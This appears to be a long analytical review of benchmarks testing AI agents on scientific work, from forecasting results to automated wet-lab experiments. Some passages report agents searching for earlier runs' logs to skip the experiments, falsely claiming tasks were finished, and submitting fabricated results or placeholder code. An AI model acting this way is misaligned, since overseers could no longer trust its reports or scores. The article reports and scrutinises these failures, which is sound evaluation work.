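A bigger problem is that the people who wrote the hints knew the answers. Much of a scientist's skill is knowing which evidence matters, and the hints supplied that knowledge. When there are only a few options, telling a model that it looked at the wrong feature nearly tells it which one to choose. In the sample-preparation task, the score rose by five points, or one criterion out of 20. GPT-6 Astra apparently switched to the laboratory's choice without improving the rest of its answer.

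A fairer test would use hints from biologists who had seen the records but not the decision. The sentence about causes and bystanders is general enough to add to every task. If it helps the model use knowledge it already has, it should raise scores on other decisions about cause and effect without lowering the rest. The team could also try hints that point to something irrelevant. If GPT-6 Astra changed its answer just as readily, the original result would mostly show that it follows suggestions.

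The hints also can't show that the laboratory chose well. LabBench treats the recorded decision as correct, but laboratories choose experiments partly based on cost, time and available equipment. In most cases nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. The laboratory's choice seems well supported in the sample-preparation task, where the agents overlooked large fragments of uncut DNA that an expert can see on the graph. The support is weaker in the drug-response task. If the laboratory planned to run two experiments anyway, an agent that named the right test but put it second made a fairly small mistake.

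A human baseline would help here, as it would with FrontierScience. Reilly and colleagues say that only human experts can reliably choose the best next experiment, but they report no human score. Independent biologists could make the same 20 decisions from the same records. If only half of them agreed with the laboratory, 40% might be a respectable score.

Gamow Labs offers to produce more such tasks "at scale" and invites AI developers to become partners. The claim that models have the knowledge but need practice using it is also the best argument for buying that data. This commercial interest is a reason to want an outside replication before relying on five runs, but outsiders can't easily do one while the tasks remain private.

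### Forecasting the result

Another approach is to ask a model to predict an experiment's result, because researchers choose experiments partly by guessing how they will turn out. Graders can then compare the prediction with the published result instead of judging the plan. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers that first appeared after March 2025. The team chose that date to keep the results out of the models' training data, and the models could not search the web.

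One question is about freezing and thawing the larvae of a marine worm with different protective chemicals, and asks which chemical gives the best survival after a short exposure. The correct option is that they all do equally well. A forecaster therefore has to consider that the experiment may find no difference, even when the question's wording suggests there is one.

The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. These scores are closer to guessing than they look, because someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score about 10% to 13%. Those questions make up 40% of the test and have three or four options each. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at about 25%, but its lead over the experts is less than two standard errors if we assume that the experts answered every question once.

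Experts were much better than models at judging when their predictions were reliable. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated infeasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated feasible. Models were right about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence and rated the prediction highly feasible.

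This difference matters more for planning than the overall scores do. If the experts had labelled every question either feasible or infeasible, with 80% accuracy on the first group and 5% on the second, an average of 20% would mean that they called one question in five feasible. A laboratory could reasonably give those experiments lower priority, since their results are fairly predictable. With a model, the laboratory wouldn't know which forecasts to use, because the model's confidence is almost unrelated to its accuracy.

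The human comparison is better than most. Sehwag and colleagues recruited people who hadn't written the questions and matched them to questions in their own subfields. About three quarters had doctorates. But the reported percentages are consistent with a group of 39 people, so some of the 33 subfields could have had only one or two experts. The 80% figure may also be based on fairly few questions.

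SciPredict also tests, indirectly but on a larger scale, the claim that models fail to use what they know. Giving models background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average. The team then removed the facts that each model could already state correctly when asked. Accuracy fell for nearly all the models, so reminding them of what they already knew had helped. Models usually did worse when they wrote their own background notes.

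This agrees with Gamow's view that models don't always use the relevant knowledge they have, but the gain was small. As with Gamow's hints, the people who chose the facts knew the result from reading the paper, so they may have unintentionally picked facts that pointed towards it.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored best on SciPredict, and both now have several successors. Those newer models would be hard to test on the same questions, because their training data may include the papers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test that avoids this problem by using 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and haven't yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result will support the hypothesis.

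If a model gives probabilities, researchers can check whether events assigned an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. But 21 results are far too few to check this at each level of confidence. Even the overall accuracy would be imprecise. With one yes-or-no forecast per result, a model that was right 70% of the time would have a standard error of ten percentage points.

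## What do tests of computational experiments show?

AI agents can now carry out computational analyses that take hours, but their results are often wrong. In a test based on published biology papers, the best agent reproduces about half of the required files. In another, where agents have to choose the method themselves, the best one solves just over a third of the problems.

Computational work is easier to check than laboratory work. The agent's code records what it did, anyone with the data can easily rerun it, and a script can compare the output with a known answer. But a program can run without errors and still analyse the data incorrectly, and sometimes the answer key is wrong too.

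### Code that runs but gives wrong results

SGI-Bench, the benchmark that compares wet-lab plans with a reference workflow, also includes dry-lab tasks in which the model completes scientific code. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* reports that the models' code usually ran but produced correct results much less often. Even strong models made mistakes in numerical integration, which approximates continuous change by adding up many small steps.

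An easy mistake in a simulation is to make the time steps too large. Suppose a substance decays continuously and 36.8% of it is left after an hour. A program that covers the hour in two steps, removing half of what remains each time, ends with 25%. With 100 steps that each remove 1% of what remains, it ends with 36.6%. Both versions run without errors, and nothing in the first version's output shows that its answer is about a third too low.

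Wrong results are harder for an agent to fix than crashes, because a crash produces an error message, while catching a wrong number requires knowing roughly what to expect. In *FrontierChallenge*, Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows and found at least one tool error in 94% of successful runs and 81% of unsuccessful ones, so visible errors clearly weren't what separated success from failure.

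### Simulated data with a known answer

OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro tests longer chains of decisions, using 129 problems in genetics and related fields (Li and Ho, 2026). Each problem gives the agent data files, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate, but no method. The agent faces 3 to 13 choices (median six) where a plausible mistake would change the answer. Li and Ho estimate that a typical problem would take an unaided expert 10 to 40 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) gives 20 to 40 hours, based on a survey of reviewers.

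In one problem, a person has tested negative for carrying a recessive disease, which affects children only if both parents pass on a faulty copy of a gene. The agent has to estimate the chance that the person is a carrier anyway, and then the risk to a child if the other parent comes from a given list. It must first discard signals that look like a deletion in the gene but come from a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere. Next, it uses control samples to work out how often the test misses carriers, a rate that depends on ancestry and the type of mutation. Finally, it has to average over all the listed partners, including those who were never tested. An agent can skip one of these steps and still get a probability that looks reasonable.

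In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems on average at its highest reasoning setting, and its Pro version solved 31.5%. The best model from another company was Claude Opus 4.8, at 16.0%. In September, OpenAI reported 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's higher score suggests that the problems or the test settings had changed, so Astra's improvement over Sol is probably closer to five points than to eight. OpenAI suggested in June that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, but Astra's score makes that look optimistic.

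Long chains of decisions produce low scores. An agent that made each of six independent decisions correctly 81% of the time would get the whole problem right only 28% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten attempts on 45.7% of the problems. If it had had a 28.7% chance of success on every attempt, it would have failed all ten on only about 3%. Occasional slips therefore can't be the main explanation for its score, and it must have been making the same kinds of mistake repeatedly on particular problems.

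Li and Ho argue that models go wrong because they notice a warning sign in the data but don't adjust the rest of the analysis to account for it. In one problem, six fragments of a protein each gave a measure of how much of the protein was present. GPT-5.5 removed four bad calibration runs and then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol also removed the bad runs, but it correctly left out two fragments because they disagreed with the others.

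The evidence for this explanation comes from selected runs and the models' own accounts of their reasoning, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers, had the slightly different impression that most agents weren't cautious enough about problems in the data. Still, Li and Ho's explanation fits the LabBench results, where agents were better at describing evidence than at acting on it.

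### Is simulated data worth the loss of realism?

Real data often allow several defensible analyses, and each extra step gives a good analyst another chance to differ from the person who wrote the answer key. If an agent makes no mistakes but makes a sound, unexpected choice at one step in ten, only about 53% of its six-step analyses will match the key (0.9⁶), so the benchmark would look difficult despite the agent's sound work.

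Simulation lets Li and Ho avoid much of this problem. They adjust the data so that reasonable differences in analysis, such as a slightly stricter cutoff for bad samples, lead to the same graded result. They also run plausible wrong analyses to make sure their answers fall outside the accepted range. The correct answer is the estimate that a sound analysis would produce from the files, which may differ from the value used to generate them. If a simulated fair coin lands heads 54 times in 100, the best estimate from the data is 54%, so requiring 50% would be unfair.

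Simulation doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. One reviewer found that a reference solution was said to use a standard method for comparing the genetics of two traits but used a different calculation. Another found a defensible way of handling uncertainty that the grader would have rejected. OpenAI corrected both problems. Its 11 reviewers examined 82 of the 129 problems, so the other 47 probably still contain some similar mistakes.

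The main drawback is a lack of realism. Li and Ho acknowledge that they don't reproduce the missing documentation, size or irregularities of real studies. The numbers can be artificial too. In the carrier problem, the published answers imply that about 28% of the potential partners are carriers, far above the rate for most serious recessive diseases. The instructions also describe the data as coming from a real experiment, presumably so that the agent won't treat the task as a puzzle.

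But the problems are puzzles in the sense that someone planted the irregularities that matter. An agent that had learned to look for planted clues might do better on GeneBench-Pro than in a laboratory, where most irregularities are harmless and the important one may be something nobody thought to simulate. So although a failure on GeneBench-Pro is fairly good evidence of a mistake in reasoning, a success is weaker evidence that the agent could handle a real dataset.

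Anthropic's BioMysteryBench offers a compromise. According to Vals AI, the benchmark removes labels from real data, such as where a sample came from, and the agent has to recover them. The data keep their natural flaws, and the answers are on record. This works only for facts that someone recorded, and some of those may be impossible to recover from the data. Up to five experts attempted each problem, and some problems went unsolved.

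### Reproducing published studies

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) uses real data on a much larger scale. It comes from Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI agents for research, and is based on 20 biology papers with public raw data, averaging 67 gigabytes per paper. The agent receives the data, the research objective and instructions on which methods to use. It has to produce 138 files, such as tables of gene activity, across the 20 tasks, and a script compares them with the published versions.

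In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score of 13 models, 48%. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* leaderboard (2026) now lists 20 models, with Gemini 4 Argon first at 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 50.2%. With only 20 tasks, the standard error of a score could be as high as 11 percentage points, so the order of the top models means little.

The grading may be somewhat too strict. A file's score is the product of one or more measures, such as how many of the right genes it lists and how closely its numbers match. A file that gets 92% on each of three measures scores 0.78, just below the pass mark of 0.80. Koch and colleagues chose the pass mark by having experts rate 25 files. The files that kept the paper's main biological meaning scored 0.80 on average, so unless they all had the same score, some of them must have fallen below the pass mark.

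Mistakes in the papers and gaps in their methods also lower the highest score an agent could reasonably reach. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra, at 49.2%, barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing human bioinformaticians with the same instructions would show how many of the remaining points are achievable.

GPT-6 Astra improved far more on Terminal-Bench-Science, but that comparison is biased in its favour. Terminal-Bench calibrated the difficulty of its 70 tasks against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reviewers rejected tasks that the best models of the time solved easily. This is a form of adversarial filtering, so some of the improvement probably comes from the choice of tasks.

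The biggest difference between BixBench3 and GeneBench-Pro is who chooses the method. BixBench3 supplies it, while GeneBench-Pro leaves it to the agent. Several models that are almost level on the first are far apart on the second:

| Model | BixBench3, method supplied (August 2026) | GeneBench-Pro, agent chooses (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 28.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.3% | 4.6% |
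| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% | 3.1% |

GLM-5.2 seems able to follow an analysis plan about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is much worse at devising one. The benchmarks also differ in their data and grading, so this is only suggestive. Rerunning GeneBench-Pro with the correct method in the instructions would test this directly. If GLM-5.2 caught up, choosing the method would be its main weakness.

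### Bad science or bad software?

A model can score low on BixBench3 for reasons other than misunderstanding the biology. Claude Opus 5 scored 40.6%, below the older Claude Opus 4.8, partly because it put some files in the wrong format on three tasks. Scores also averaged 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data, compared with 34% to 37% on smaller ones. The largest dataset was 241 gigabytes and the agent's computer had 128 gigabytes of memory, so the agent had to process the data in pieces, which is a useful skill but has little to do with biological knowledge.

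Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review every run and label what went wrong. Among the quarter of runs with the lowest scores, stopping early was twice as common as in all runs, and getting stuck repeating a failed step was 2.2 times as common. Faulty software set-up, incomplete data and invented or placeholder results were also more common. Wrong settings for a scientific method were less common, probably because many of these runs ended before the agent could apply the method. The lowest scores are therefore a poor measure of scientific ability, and scientific mistakes are easier to find in runs that got further.

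GPT-5.5 was given each run's grades when it assigned the labels, which may have biased it toward finding faults in failed runs. The number of labels closely tracks the models' scores, but this would be more impressive if the grades had been hidden.

It is also unclear how much mistakes accumulate during an analysis. In a separate summary of the results, Koch (2026) writes that performance generally declined as agents moved further from the raw data. On average, models passed 30% of the files that came directly from the data and 24% of those three or more steps away. But the full paper also reports 44% for files two steps away, which the summary leaves out.

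Accumulating mistakes can't explain why the second step went better than the first. The first-step files may come from harder tasks, or they may be harder to match closely enough to pass. For example, a table of raw counts has to agree with the published one for thousands of genes, but small differences in it may hardly change a later list of genes that responded to a drug.

### Experiments in invented worlds

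Duan and colleagues use SciGym to test how well a model decides what to try next, which agents that reproduce a published study don't have to do. The model designs a series of experiments on simulated biological systems and uses the results to infer how those systems work.

ARIA, a British research funding agency, invented worlds with their own laws of nature. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built an agent called Albert that explores five such worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules and three to six mock instruments. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

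GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

The rules don't hold on Earth, so a model can't recall them from a textbook. These results are good evidence that models can discover something by experiment, but they don't show that a model could do the same in real chemistry, where experts use a great deal of existing knowledge to choose which experiments to run. ARIA's worlds test general reasoning more than specialised reasoning.

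The scoring is also generous. Each model had three runs in every world, and only the best one counted. If a model had a 50% chance of finding each of five rules in any one run, it would average 2.5 rules per run, but its best run out of three would average 3.4. The scoring also did not penalise wrong rules, so a model that submitted three correct rules and ten false ones would score the same as one that submitted only the three correct ones, even though the second set would be far more useful to a scientist.

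Rowstron and Chadha also found that some agents searched for the logs of earlier runs when they had access to them. An agent that reads old logs may find the rules without doing the experiments, so the team now isolates each run. BixBench3 has a similar risk because the answers are in published papers, so a language model reviews requests for web pages and blocks any that could reveal the results.

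### Finished, according to the agent

Agents often say they have finished when they haven't. Su and colleagues at the AI company Apodex tested this on the 97 workflows in FrontierChallenge, which range from quantum chemistry to life science. In one workflow, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It has to measure the gap in each image, compare two groups over time and hand in a script, two tables, two plots and a report. A run passes only if everything meets the requirements.

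GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 tied for the best result, each passing 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). Yet GPT-5.6 Sol earned 87.9% of the available points on average, which means many of its failed submissions were mostly complete.

Su and colleagues searched the final messages of 970 runs for claims that the task was complete. They found such claims in 90.1% of the runs that passed and 75.5% of those that failed. Only 121 runs passed, so about 750 messages contained the claim, and only about 109 of those, or 15%, came from runs that passed. The pass rate across all runs was 12%, so a claim of completion added almost no information about whether a run had passed.

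Many of these false reports may be unintentional, as an agent that has missed one requirement might not detect the error. That explanation is less plausible for the runs that earned less than half of the points, 61% of which still ended with a claim of completion.

The grading may have made some claims look false when they weren't. GPT-5.6 Sol judges some of the criteria, three times each, and a submission needs an average of at least 99.9 points out of 100 to pass. If a task had ten such criteria and the judge wrongly rejected good work 2% of the time, a perfect submission would pass only about 55% of the time, because all 30 verdicts would have to be correct.

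This could help explain the strangest results. No agent passed any of the six electrochemistry tasks, although the best average score on them was 94.9. The judge identified shortfalls in 85% of the failed electrochemistry submissions, 95% of those in analytical chemistry and 97% of those in materials characterisation, the three areas with the lowest pass rates. The figure was 43% in quantum chemistry, where the best agent passed 60% of the tasks. Chemists could check a few dozen of the rejected submissions to find out whether the agents or the judge had made the mistakes.

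Invented results are more serious than an overconfident final message, and graders can miss them. AstaBench, from the research institute Ai2, includes tasks in which an agent takes a research idea all the way to working code and a written report. In 2025, the best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps on the hardest of these tasks, but it completed only 3% of the tasks perfectly. (An agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 70% of the time would also finish about 3% of its tasks.)

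Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that a newer judge model penalises fabricated results and placeholder code more reliably than the old one. Some earlier scores had therefore included points for work that the agent hadn't done. Ai2 regraded the old results to keep its leaderboard scores comparable. The new judge is a Claude model, and Claude Opus 4.7 leads the category that the judge grades, so self-preference may have affected the ranking.

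### Tools, time and money

Tests of one model under different conditions show that an agent's score depends on its budget and instructions as well as its model and tools. On GeneBench-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7% with no extra reasoning and 28.7% with maximum reasoning. This 25-point difference is about twice the gap between Sol's best score and Claude Opus 4.8's.

Giving agents more tools doesn't always help. In a second ARIA test, agents had to mix 40 base compounds to make the best possible material, and each experiment lowered their score. Some could only use the instruments, while others could also write code, keep notes on good strategies from earlier runs, or both. Over 50 runs per set-up, Rowstron and Chadha found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from the additions. Writing code sometimes helped agents search for better mixtures, but it also led to long debugging sessions.

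Testers have to decide whether every model should use the same tools. Koch and colleagues gave all their models the same five tools, which makes the comparison fairer but may suit some models better than others. Terminal-Bench lists each model with a named agent program, such as Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex. Testing models in these programs is closer to how people use them, but a difference in scores could come from either the model or the program.

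Su and colleagues' results show how hard it is to measure the effect of the program. Apodex's own model passed 12 of 97 tasks with the company's team of agents and 10 with Claude Code. With one run each, that difference could easily be luck.

Time limits and costs vary just as much. BixBench3 allows 24 hours per task, and the average attempt in August took 6.8 hours and cost $43. On FrontierChallenge, GPT-5.6 Sol's median time was under eight minutes. Higher spending on BixBench3 didn't reliably produce better results. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the most, at $129 per task, but scored 24.8%. GPT-6 Luna scored 36.9% for $1.18, and GPT-6 Sol scored 47.0% for $13.46.

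On AstaBench, higher scores usually cost more. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 58.0% at $3.54 per problem, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61. Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher than Opus 4.6 on the complete research projects, but it took 54% more steps and cost 65% more. Some of that improvement might come from the extra work rather than better decisions, and comparing the models at equal cost would help separate the two.

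OpenAI argues that even unreliable agents could be worth using, because an attempt at a GeneBench-Pro problem costs several dollars while an expert's time would cost thousands. That comparison leaves out the cost of checking the answers. If two thirds of them are wrong and the agent can't identify the wrong ones, an expert may have to redo much of the analysis. The savings would be larger on tasks where checking an answer is much quicker than finding it.

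A model's safety restrictions can also affect its score, depending on how the tester treats refusals. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its GeneBench-Pro results because of refusals, as it did with LifeSciBench. Vals AI counts a refusal on BioMysteryBench as a failure. Edison Scientific lists Claude Fable 5.1 "with fallback", which presumably means that another model took over when it refused.

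## What changes when the experiment is carried out in a real laboratory?

Instruments drift, samples vary and every measurement contains some error, so repeating a physical experiment rarely gives the same result, whereas rerunning a program on the same data usually does. A bad result may mean that the plan was wrong or that someone carried out a good plan badly. Physical tests of AI models are therefore harder to interpret than simulated ones.

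### Noise, drift and too few repeats

Noise is random variation between measurements, while drift is a lasting change. Suppose the volume a pipette delivers varies randomly by about 3%, and the pipette then drifts and starts to deliver 5% too little. Noise alone typically makes two readings differ by about 4% (3% × √2), so one reading before the change and one after wouldn't reveal the fault. Four before and four after would make it fairly clear. But AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam), the benchmark that connects models to automated laboratories, allows only 12 rounds of experiments for most of its optimisation tasks. If each round gave one reading, this check would take eight of them.

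Repeats are scarce because they take time and money. Zitnik (2026) adds in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test often answers only part of the question. AISLE's organisers chose chemistry that is cheap, quick and easy to repeat, and its 4,079 physical tests still took 46,626 minutes of machine time, about 11 minutes each. At that speed, 100 tests in a row take 19 hours, but they would take more than six months if each test took two days.

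Simulated laboratories avoid most of this cost. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 simulated tasks built from real laboratory records. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0. But a simulation can include only the faults its makers know about.

### Seven models in two laboratories

AISLE's first results, from November 2026, come from automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore. Seven models proposed experiments, machines carried them out, and sensors returned measurements for the models to use in the next round. The tasks included mixing solutions to match a target colour, dispensing thick liquids and working out a chemical property from spectra.

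Each laboratory has its own equipment and control software, so the organisers wrote a common interface that gives every model the same tasks and permitted actions, and returns results in the same format. It also records what the model proposed, whether the equipment carried it out properly and what the sensors measured. The team needed nine months to get all this working, according to *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

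The interface makes it fair to compare two models in one laboratory, but tasks can still be harder in one laboratory than in another. DeepTech reports that 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard on a four-ingredient task, compared with 15 runs on the corresponding task in Singapore. If Singapore also had 54 runs, the success rates were 6% and 28%, a difference of more than three standard errors. The organisers deliberately keep such differences to test how models cope with different equipment. A fair ranking therefore requires every model to do the same tasks in the same laboratories, preferably in a mixed order so that a drifting instrument doesn't affect one model more than another.

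On a task with eight ingredients, none of the 54 runs met the standard. The true success rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Among the models that completed every part of the physical testing, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 41.19 out of 100. DeepTech's scores for GPT-6 Astra come from simulation, so GPT-5.5's first place doesn't mean that it is better than Astra in a laboratory. DeepTech names GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek among the seven participants in the physical testing and also describes a run by Kimi, but among these it gives a version number only for GPT-5.5.

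The score of 41.19 combines results for optimising recipes, respecting safety limits, adapting to equipment changes and interpreting spectra and images, so it isn't a success rate. It isn't entirely physical either, because the safety test ran only in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored just 16.5 for physical optimisation, so other parts of the test must have raised its overall score.

A strict standard could explain some of the fall from GPT-5.5's simulated score of 90.7. If the permitted error were one standard deviation of the measurement noise, even a perfect recipe would meet the standard only 68% of the time. Repeatedly running a recipe known to be good would show the best score the equipment allows.

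Testing an ordinary optimisation method on the same equipment would also help explain the low scores. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a suitable set-up, in which a robot mixes dyes to match a target and either an AI agent or Bayesian optimisation chooses the next mixture. If Bayesian optimisation also did badly on AISLE's tasks, the low scores would reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than a weakness specific to language models.

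### When the equipment goes wrong

In some AISLE runs, the organisers introduced a hidden pipetting error partway through. Models returned to the target range in 12 of the 20 runs that the error affected. Gemini, which had the best score for physical optimisation, did not recover in any of its three runs. But a model with a 60% chance of recovering in each run would still fail all three about 6% of the time. A comparison based on three runs makes it hard to accept 机器之心's description of AISLE as an extremely precise ruler.

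Records of individual runs show that Claude repeated an old recipe, got a clearly different result and concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency, but attributed it to instability or noise and never recovered.

Mixing old and new data is a serious mistake. If a pipette starts delivering 10% too little, and a model averages six readings from before the change with two from after it, the model will estimate the shortfall at only 2.5%. Claude did the difficult part by noticing the change, but didn't discard the old readings.

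机器之心 criticises the models for compensating for the error without recognising that the equipment needed recalibration. That criticism is fair only if the interface let the models request recalibration. When an interface allows this, requesting it is clearly better, because compensating may rescue the current experiment but leaves the pipette faulty for the next user.

Other results also suggest that skill in one part of laboratory work doesn't guarantee skill in another. No model led in all four parts of AISLE. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which tested an agent on two working laboratory platforms as well as in computational benchmarks, found that optimising well and operating reliably are distinct properties. In the earlier *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), models operated an atomic force microscope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did unexpectedly badly, although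 it excelled at answering questions about materials. Small changes to the wording of the instructions also greatly affected GPT-4o's performance.

### Staying within safety limits

In AISLE's safety test, models had to optimise while avoiding certain results. In a colour-matching task, for example, the organisers marked some ranges of colour as unsafe and told the models about them in advance. No model achieved a full pass, which required reaching the target without entering a forbidden range.

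At least one of these failures looks more like overconfidence than knowing rule-breaking, which is how 机器之心 describes them. GLM predicted that its next mixture would have a safe colour difference of about 1.02, but the simulation returned about 1.97. In the next round, when a careful experimenter would have left a wider margin, GLM again wrongly predicted a safe result, and the run ended.

A full pass is a demanding standard, since a model that stayed within the limits in 95% of rounds would get through all 12 only about half the time. But every model had a pass rate of zero, which suggests much lower reliability than that. Models that are good at the underlying task can also have this problem. DeepTech reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.5 for optimisation in simulation and 25.0 for safety.

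The hazards were invented and the experiments simulated, so these scores don't measure how often a model would cause an accident in a real laboratory. In physical experiments, noise and drift would make results harder to predict, so models would need even wider safety margins.

### Two successful demonstrations

Companies have also reported successes with AI-designed experiments. In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 propose changes to a routine procedure for cloning DNA. Scientists carried out the proposals and uploaded the data, but gave GPT-5 no scientific guidance. The improved procedure yielded 79 times as many verified clones as the standard one from the same amount of starting DNA.

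The 79-fold gain combines changes to two stages of the procedure. When each was tested separately, the mechanism that OpenAI presents as novel improved the yield 2.6 times. A simple change in handling improved it 36 times, and other researchers had already reported a similar idea. The combined gain is much closer to the product of the two (about 94) than to their sum (about 39), although OpenAI calls the effect "additive".

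GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of one stage over five rounds, and 13 versions of the other in a single round. The scientists measured each version once, which makes the best ones look better than they are. If all 44 had matched the standard procedure, and single measurements had varied by 30%, the best would have looked about 66% better by luck. When the scientists retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. The published gains come from three independent repeats of the winning versions, so luck in the first measurements can't account for a 79-fold improvement.

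The experiment compared GPT-5's procedure with a standard one, not with what experienced scientists could have achieved in the same 57 attempts. A large gain could mean that GPT-5 is very good at improving procedures, or that this one was easy to improve for anyone free to change it. OpenAI doesn't expect the new version of the first stage to replace the standard one for most uses, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

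OpenAI's study with Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds automated laboratories, was far larger. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a fluorescent protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months. The system cut the cost of making the protein by about 40% compared with a benchmark from the Stanford laboratory of Michael Jewett, who called the result "a pretty big deal".

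The 40% saving is measured against a previously reported figure, so it doesn't show how much came from GPT-5's choices and how much from the number of tests. Even a random search of 36,000 mixtures would have a 97% chance of trying at least one from the best 0.01% of all possible mixtures. Comparing GPT-5 with a random search, a statistical method and a team of biochemists, all given the same robots and number of tests, would show what GPT-5 added. The study does show that a model can keep a very large series of experiments going, with each round of analysis and design taking about an hour.

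### Why one success isn't a success rate

Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many projects the model attempted. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 5%. Companies also choose which projects to announce. If ten teams each had a 10% chance of an impressive result, there would be a 65% chance that at least one team had such a result to announce.

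The projects were also well suited to AI. OpenAI chose a procedure with a clear measure of success, controlled ingredients and cycles of one or two days. The fluorescent protein in the Ginkgo study gives a fast, unambiguous signal. These were sensible choices for a first attempt, but much of biology offers neither quick results nor a single number to improve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that such studies show models can complete parts of the experimental cycle in a limited set-up, but don't establish "an unattended general scientist".

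According to 机器之心, Anthropic reported that Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After screening, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 of those (8%) met the standard for binding. That rate is useful to anyone planning a similar screen, but it comes from one project, so it doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

To measure that, researchers could choose 20 procedures in advance, give a model a fixed number of rounds on each and publish all 20 results. Human teams would need the same number of rounds, and the researchers would have to decide beforehand how large an improvement counts as a success.

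### Was it the plan or the execution?

One comparison in the cloning study helps separate the quality of a plan from the quality of its execution. Human scientists and a robot each ran both the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The robot produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the humans, but the improved version beat the standard one by a similar factor in both cases, 2.39 for the humans and 2.13 for the robot.

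Running the standard procedure on the same robotic equipment showed that GPT-5's plan was good and the robot's execution was poor. Without that run, the plan would have looked like a failure, because the robot's yield from the improved version was only about a fifth of what humans got from the standard one.

This method works less well if a new plan is unusually sensitive to handling. OpenAI thinks several of GPT-5's proposals had this problem, which could explain why their early results didn't hold up. A proposal that works only when experts carry it out is partly a planning failure, since a good plan should allow for ordinary variation in the laboratory.

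An independent measurement can also help separate an agent's errors from errors in preparing the samples. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), an automated system prepares dye mixtures and an agent has to work out what is in them. The mixtures don't come out exactly as intended, so the researchers also take a reference measurement. Suppose a mixture should contain 40% red dye but contains 42%, and the agent reports 45%. The report differs from the intended value by five percentage points, of which three are the agent's error and two come from the preparation.

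In AISLE's test with thick liquids, the models' combined success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the liquid became thicker. The models may have chosen poor settings, or the equipment may handle thick liquids badly whatever the settings. The test did not include a run with an expert's settings on the same machine, which would help to show which explanation is right.

People can also hide planning errors by correcting them. In the Ginkgo study, GPT-5 included so many ingredients in some mixtures that it specified a negative amount of water. Ginkgo's staff ran those experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. That was a reasonable way to get useful data, but a benchmark based only on the final results would not have shown that the original plans were impossible. Logs should include every human correction along with the outcome.

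### A trial with 153 novices

Execution matters even more when inexperienced people do the work. From June to August 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices in a laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Of these, 77 were assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Assessors judged the results without knowing who was in which group.

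The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed a sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, which was not a significant difference.

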